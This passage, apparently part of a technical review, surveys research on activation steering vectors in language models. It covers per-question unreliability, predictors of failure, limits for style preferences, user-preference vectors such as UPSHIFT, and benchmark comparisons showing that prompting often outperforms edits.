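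Leaving the prompt unedited mostly weakened the edits. For honesty, it lowered the uniform edit's score from 75 to 38 and raised coherence only from 89 to 91. For compassion, it lowered the score from 78 to 62 and raised coherence from 87 to 93. These results look more like trading score for coherence than improving the tradeoff between them.

Selective edits had a clearer advantage in long conversations. Herbster and colleagues ran 40 conversations of 10 turns each between the edited model and a simulated user in emotional distress. Coherence declined over the 10 turns under the uniform edit but held steady under both selective edits. The uniform edit caused the most repetition of earlier sentences and phrases, and the mirror edit the least, both in these conversations and in 20 five-turn conversations about honesty. The model kept the intended trait throughout under all three methods. The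 decline is the kind of build-up the previous section raised as a possibility, but the experiment does not separate the effect of stored hidden states from that of the repetitive text already in the conversation.

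## Do edits hold up on new inputs, and does prompting do better?

An edit that works well on average can have no effect, or the opposite effect, on many inputs. Vectors for writing preferences often weaken when the task changes or when several are combined. In the main published comparison, models had to work a named concept into their answers, and a written instruction did better on average than any edit.

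### What an average can hide

In 2024, Tan and colleagues measured steerability for each question separately, on 40 datasets and two models. In every dataset, the edit moved answers toward the target on some questions and away from it on others. In several datasets, it moved them away on almost half of the questions. In datasets where edits worked well, such as corrigibility, most steerability values clustered around one positive value. The values often formed two clusters, one of them sometimes negative, in datasets where edits worked poorly.

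The answer format explained part of this. Suppose each unit of edit strength adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the target answer but also adds 1 to the log-odds of "B" over "A". The slope is then 1.5 when B is the target and −0.5 when A is. If each letter is the target half the time, the average slope is 0.5, which looks like a modest success even though the edit makes the target answer less likely on half of the questions. Shuffling the letters removes this bias from the average but not from individual answers.

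Tan and colleagues found such biases even after shuffling the letters. Models were usually easier to steer towards "Yes" than "No", while the letter they were easier to steer towards varied between datasets. These biases explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. Correcting for the unedited model's bias towards one letter would not remove them, because that changes the starting log-odds and not how much the edit shifts them.

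The researchers then added text to the system or user message that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the usual prompts mostly stayed easy to steer with the added text (rank correlation 0.89 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 0.69 in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat), but average steerability fell, especially in Qwen. Vectors also transferred slightly better between prompts under which the unedited model behaved similarly. This is a drawback because people usually want an edit to produce behaviour that the model does not already show.

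### Warning signs in the training differences

The behaviours that were hard to steer were largely the same in both models, which suggests that the cause lies in the behaviours or their datasets. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun looked for the cause in the training differences, using 36 multiple-choice datasets and Llama-2-7B-Chat.

One predictor is how closely the differences agree with the steering vector built from them:

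agreement = average of (dᵢ·v) / (|dᵢ||v|),

where dᵢ is the difference between the hidden states for one pair of answers and v is the average of all the differences. Suppose three quarters of the pairs differ by (1, 0) and the rest by (−1, 0). Then v is (0.5, 0), and the agreement is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The vector suits the majority but points the wrong way for the other quarter. If new inputs divide in the same way, the edit will backfire on a quarter of them. Braun found that edits were more reliable for behaviours with higher agreement.

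Edits were also more reliable when the positive and negative hidden states were better separated along v. A common measure of separation divides the gap between the two averages by the standard deviation within the groups. If the averages are 3 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a score of 4 and almost no overlap, while a standard deviation of 2 gives a score of 1 and a lot of overlap. In one comparison described earlier, separation alone was no better than chance at choosing a layer. The two results are compatible because separation can help predict which behaviours are hard to steer without predicting the best layer for steering each one.

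Training prompts worded in seven different ways produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and their success was correlated across datasets. Braun concludes that a vector is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model, so it doesn't establish that removing the inconsistent pairs would fix a bad vector. But both predictors take little compute and can be calculated before anyone tests the edit.

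### Which writing preferences can a vector express?

Multiple-choice tests reveal little about preferences over style. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested preferences for 36 style traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model answered short questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, with instructions to show a trait or avoid it. For each trait, the researchers computed a difference-of-means vector from these answers, then chose a layer (16 or 20) and the strength that made the trait most pronounced while keeping a judge's coherence rating at least 75 out of 100.

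The two models shared six of their ten most effective traits: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and words in capitals. They also shared six of their ten least effective traits: rhyme, screenplay format, tweet style, question-and-answer format, third-person narration and conditional expressions. Some traits worked well in only one model, such as emojis in Qwen and onomatopoeia in Llama.

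Subbiah and colleagues suggest that vectors work best for traits that resemble a model's usual style and affect the whole text. Rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines, but a fixed vector pushes every token in the same direction. This explanation fits rhyme better than some other traits. Third-person narration steered badly though it affects the whole text, and rhetorical questions steered well though they appear only occasionally. Some failures may also come from the search, which covered two layers and rated each setting on only five questions.

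### From short answers to summaries and emails

Subbiah and colleagues next applied the vectors to longer tasks, asking the models to summarise articles or write emails based on a supplied text. Many traits became noticeably weaker. In both models, second-person narration and headers transferred poorly, but tweet style became stronger. More traits weakened in summaries than in emails, perhaps because summaries are usually impersonal.

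However, the two tasks used different traits. For example, the summaries had to use rhymes or similes, and the emails had to use sarcasm or emojis. The comparison can't separate the effects of task and trait, and it doesn't test whether a vector that works in summaries also works in emails. GPT-4.1-mini rated the short answers from 0 to 100, but GPT-4o rated the longer texts from −2 to 2. Some of the apparent losses and gains, including the surprising improvement in tweet style, could come from this change of judge. Using one judge for both settings would measure transfer more cleanly.

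### Combining several preferences

A user may want an answer that is both formal and brief, which requires two edits at once. Subbiah and colleagues tested several ways to combine two vectors, using the short questions. The table shows the average expression of the two traits, the change from using each vector alone, and coherence, all on a 100-point scale.

| Method | Qwen, expression | Qwen, change | Qwen, coherence | Llama, expression | Llama, change | Llama, coherence |
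|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | 46.8 | −28.5 | 36.8 | 56.5 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Edit at different layers | 49.9 | −26.6 | 40.5 | 53.0 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average at tuned strengths | 45.4 | −29.9 | 47.9 | 52.3 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal lengths, layer 16 | 36.5 | −40.1 | 97.0 | 46.2 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal lengths, layer 20 | 56.4 | −20.1 | 75.9 | 49.2 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

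Every method lost at least 15 points of expression. The equal-length methods kept the text much more coherent, but they may simply have made weaker edits. They use

h′ = h + α × (1/n) × Σ vⱼ/|vⱼ|,

so each of n vectors contributes a length of α/n. The researchers set α to twice the average length of a steering vector at that layer. With two traits, each vector is therefore added at about its ordinary length, which corresponds to a strength of about 1. When they tuned vectors individually, they started with strengths from 1 to 5.

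With four traits, each vector contributes only half as much as with two. On the summaries and emails, adding more traits to the equal-length methods lowered expression and raised coherence, as weakening the edit would. With four traits, most methods produced weak expression or none. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising α as the number of traits grows, which would mean retuning it for each combination. Their results don't yet show whether the vectors interfere with each other or are just scaled down too much.

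### A vector learned from a user's feedback

*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) computes one vector for everything a particular user tends to ask for, instead of combining traits. When someone replies "make it shorter" or "show the derivation", the model writes a new answer. UPSHIFT subtracts the hidden state for the first answer in the conversation from the state for a later one, then averages these differences over many conversations. Changes specific to one topic should mostly cancel, leaving the changes the user requests repeatedly. The user never has to describe a preference, and the old conversations take up no room in the prompt.

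The researchers tested the method on 40 simulated users. A language model played each user, based on a public LinkedIn profile, and held 60 conversations each with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Another model, which saw the same profile, then judged answers on ten new topics per user. Every version of the edit beat the unedited model. The best version averaged the hidden states over all tokens of the final answer in each conversation and used an edit strength of 0.05. It raised the average Elo rating from 1364 to 1605 for Qwen3-8B and from 1342 to 1592 for Qwen3-32B. Under the usual Elo formula, a model with this lead would win about 80% of comparisons with the unedited model.

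The vector's direction matters, since reversing it made the answers worse for the same user by about 240 and 282 Elo points in the two models at that strength. In a test with five users, a user's own vector beat other users' vectors by 32 to 105 points, depending on the model and settings, which corresponds to winning 55% to 65% of comparisons. This smaller gap suggests that much of the gain comes from changes that most of the simulated users would like, although the ratings come from separate tests and can't simply be subtracted.

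The profiles listed jobs and biographical facts, but not what kinds of answers the person preferred. The simulated user and the judge therefore both had to guess what such a person would want, and may have relied on the same stereotypes. A trial with real users would test whether the vectors capture individual preferences. Wang and colleagues also warn that what a user prefers may conflict with accuracy or safety. Preference edits can also alter refusals and other safety behaviour.

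### Does the vector carry the intended concept?

A steering vector can raise a score without representing the concept it is named after. Yuan and Vlachos (2026) show this with a logic task in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to label a statement as an entailment or a contradiction of a given fact. It correctly accepted that if Alice is a friend of Bob, then Bob is a friend of Alice, but it also accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice. It labeled all 4,957 contradictions in the test as entailments.

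The researchers computed a vector from the difference between questions the model got right and questions it got wrong, and added it at layer 13 of 16. When they applied the edit only to contradictions, the model got all of them right. When they applied it at the same strength, 1.5, to 500 entailments, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model called 298 of them contradictions.

This is because nearly all the training questions that the model got right were entailments, and nearly all those it got wrong were contradictions. The difference between the two groups therefore reflects the labels at least as much as the quality of the reasoning. Consistent with this, editing only the token where the model writes its label had the full effect, while editing only the reasoning before it had none. Adding a constant to the label's logit also matched the edit's accuracy on the contradictions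 and on three other reasoning tests.

The effect of lower strengths is uncertain because the paper's text and its table of strengths conflict. According to the text, no strength fixes the contradictions without harming the entailments, but the table shows perfect accuracy on the whole test at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and a collapse only at 1.5 and above. Even if the table is right, the vector need not encode any logic. As in the earlier example of a bias towards "Yes", a fixed push towards one label could explain both the perfect score and the collapse. If the model's bias towards "entailment" is stronger on entailments than on contradictions, a moderate push towards "contradiction" can make every answer correct, while a larger one makes every answer "contradiction".

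Yuan and Vlachos recommend testing an edit on related questions that the model already answers correctly. The same idea applies to preferences. If the cautious answer was "No" in every training example, a vector for caution may only make the model say "No". Testing the vector on questions where the cautious answer is "Yes" would show whether it makes the model more cautious.

### Edits against prompts

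*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct comparison with prompting. It had Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B follow ordinary instructions while working a given concept into the answer, with 500 concepts for each layer tested. The score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of a judge's ratings for concept, relevance and fluency, as in the capability tests described earlier.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
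|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

The prompt's score varies with the layer only because each layer has its own set of concepts. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one vector both to detect a concept and to produce it. Averaged over the four columns, prompting scored 0.894, ReFT-r1 0.543 and difference of means 0.239. In the smaller model, LoReFT, which the benchmark groups with fine-tuning although it edits hidden states, scored about the same as prompting. In the larger model, prompting scored far higher than every other method, probably because larger models follow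 instructions better.

The edits were tuned more than the prompts, which gave the edits an advantage. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 edit strengths, chose the best one on five instructions and scored it on five others. A language model wrote one prompt for each concept, and they tested no alternatives. Choosing among 14 prompt wordings in the same way would make the tuning more equal and would be expected, if anything, to help the prompts.

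Other features of the benchmark probably held the simpler edits back. Wu and colleagues tested two fixed layers in each model, and difference of means did nearly twice as well at the earlier one. They also had GPT-4o-mini write the positive examples and Gemma write the negative ones. A difference-of-means vector would therefore capture both the concept and any general difference between the two models' writing. Computing the vector from Gemma's own answers, as Subbiah and colleagues did with their models, would remove that problem.

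The benchmark also measures something narrower than preference, namely whether the model mentions a concept that may have nothing to do with the question. Its results don't show whether a prompt could control Gemma's choice between two tasks as reliably as Gilg and colleagues' edits did.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later retested sparse autoencoders, the weakest part of the benchmark. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions in a large dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, can serve as a steering vector if someone can work out what it represents. AxBench relied on automatically written descriptions of the features, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen matched features in Gemma-2-9B to the tags, such as "baseball", that people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.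 They chose among 20 steering strengths for each feature.

With features chosen this way, the edits came close to AxBench's score for LoRA on several of the sites but still trailed prompting, even though the prompts were again untuned. The comparison with LoRA favours the edits, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts and Jørgensen and Hansen did not run LoRA on the new ones. When they reran prompting, its score also rose, possibly because the new labels were simpler, and LoRA might have improved for the same reason. They also kept only the features that best matched a tag and passed a test meant to predict how well they steer, so the results describe favourable cases. Still, the retest shows that poor descriptions caused much of the original failure.

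### What an edit offers that a prompt does not

A prompt can ask for "slightly" or "much" more formality, but the size of the change depends on the model. The strength of an edit can take any value. In the slang example from the first section, a strength of 0.5 would raise the probability of consenting from 69% to 80%, and 0.6 would raise it to 82%. Control is less smooth in free text. In AxBench, answers became steadily less relevant as the strength increased, and at the earlier layers the target concept eventually faded too.

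An edit adds no text to the prompt and can capture a preference the user has never put into words. But the developer needs access to the model's hidden states and has to compute a new vector for each model. For a preference that is easy to state, the evidence supports trying a prompt first.

Editing and prompting can also work together. Wang and colleagues separately tested UPSHIFT on PrefEval, a set of 1,000 conversations in which the user expresses a preference and, after a long stretch of unrelated dialogue, asks a question to which it applies. The preference is already in the prompt, but the model may fail to use it. An edit at a strength of 0.05 raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 78.4% to 83.6% when it had to choose the answer that fit the preference, and from 68.8% to 76.4% when it had to write one. They did not compare the edit with repeating the preference just before the question, which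 would be simpler.
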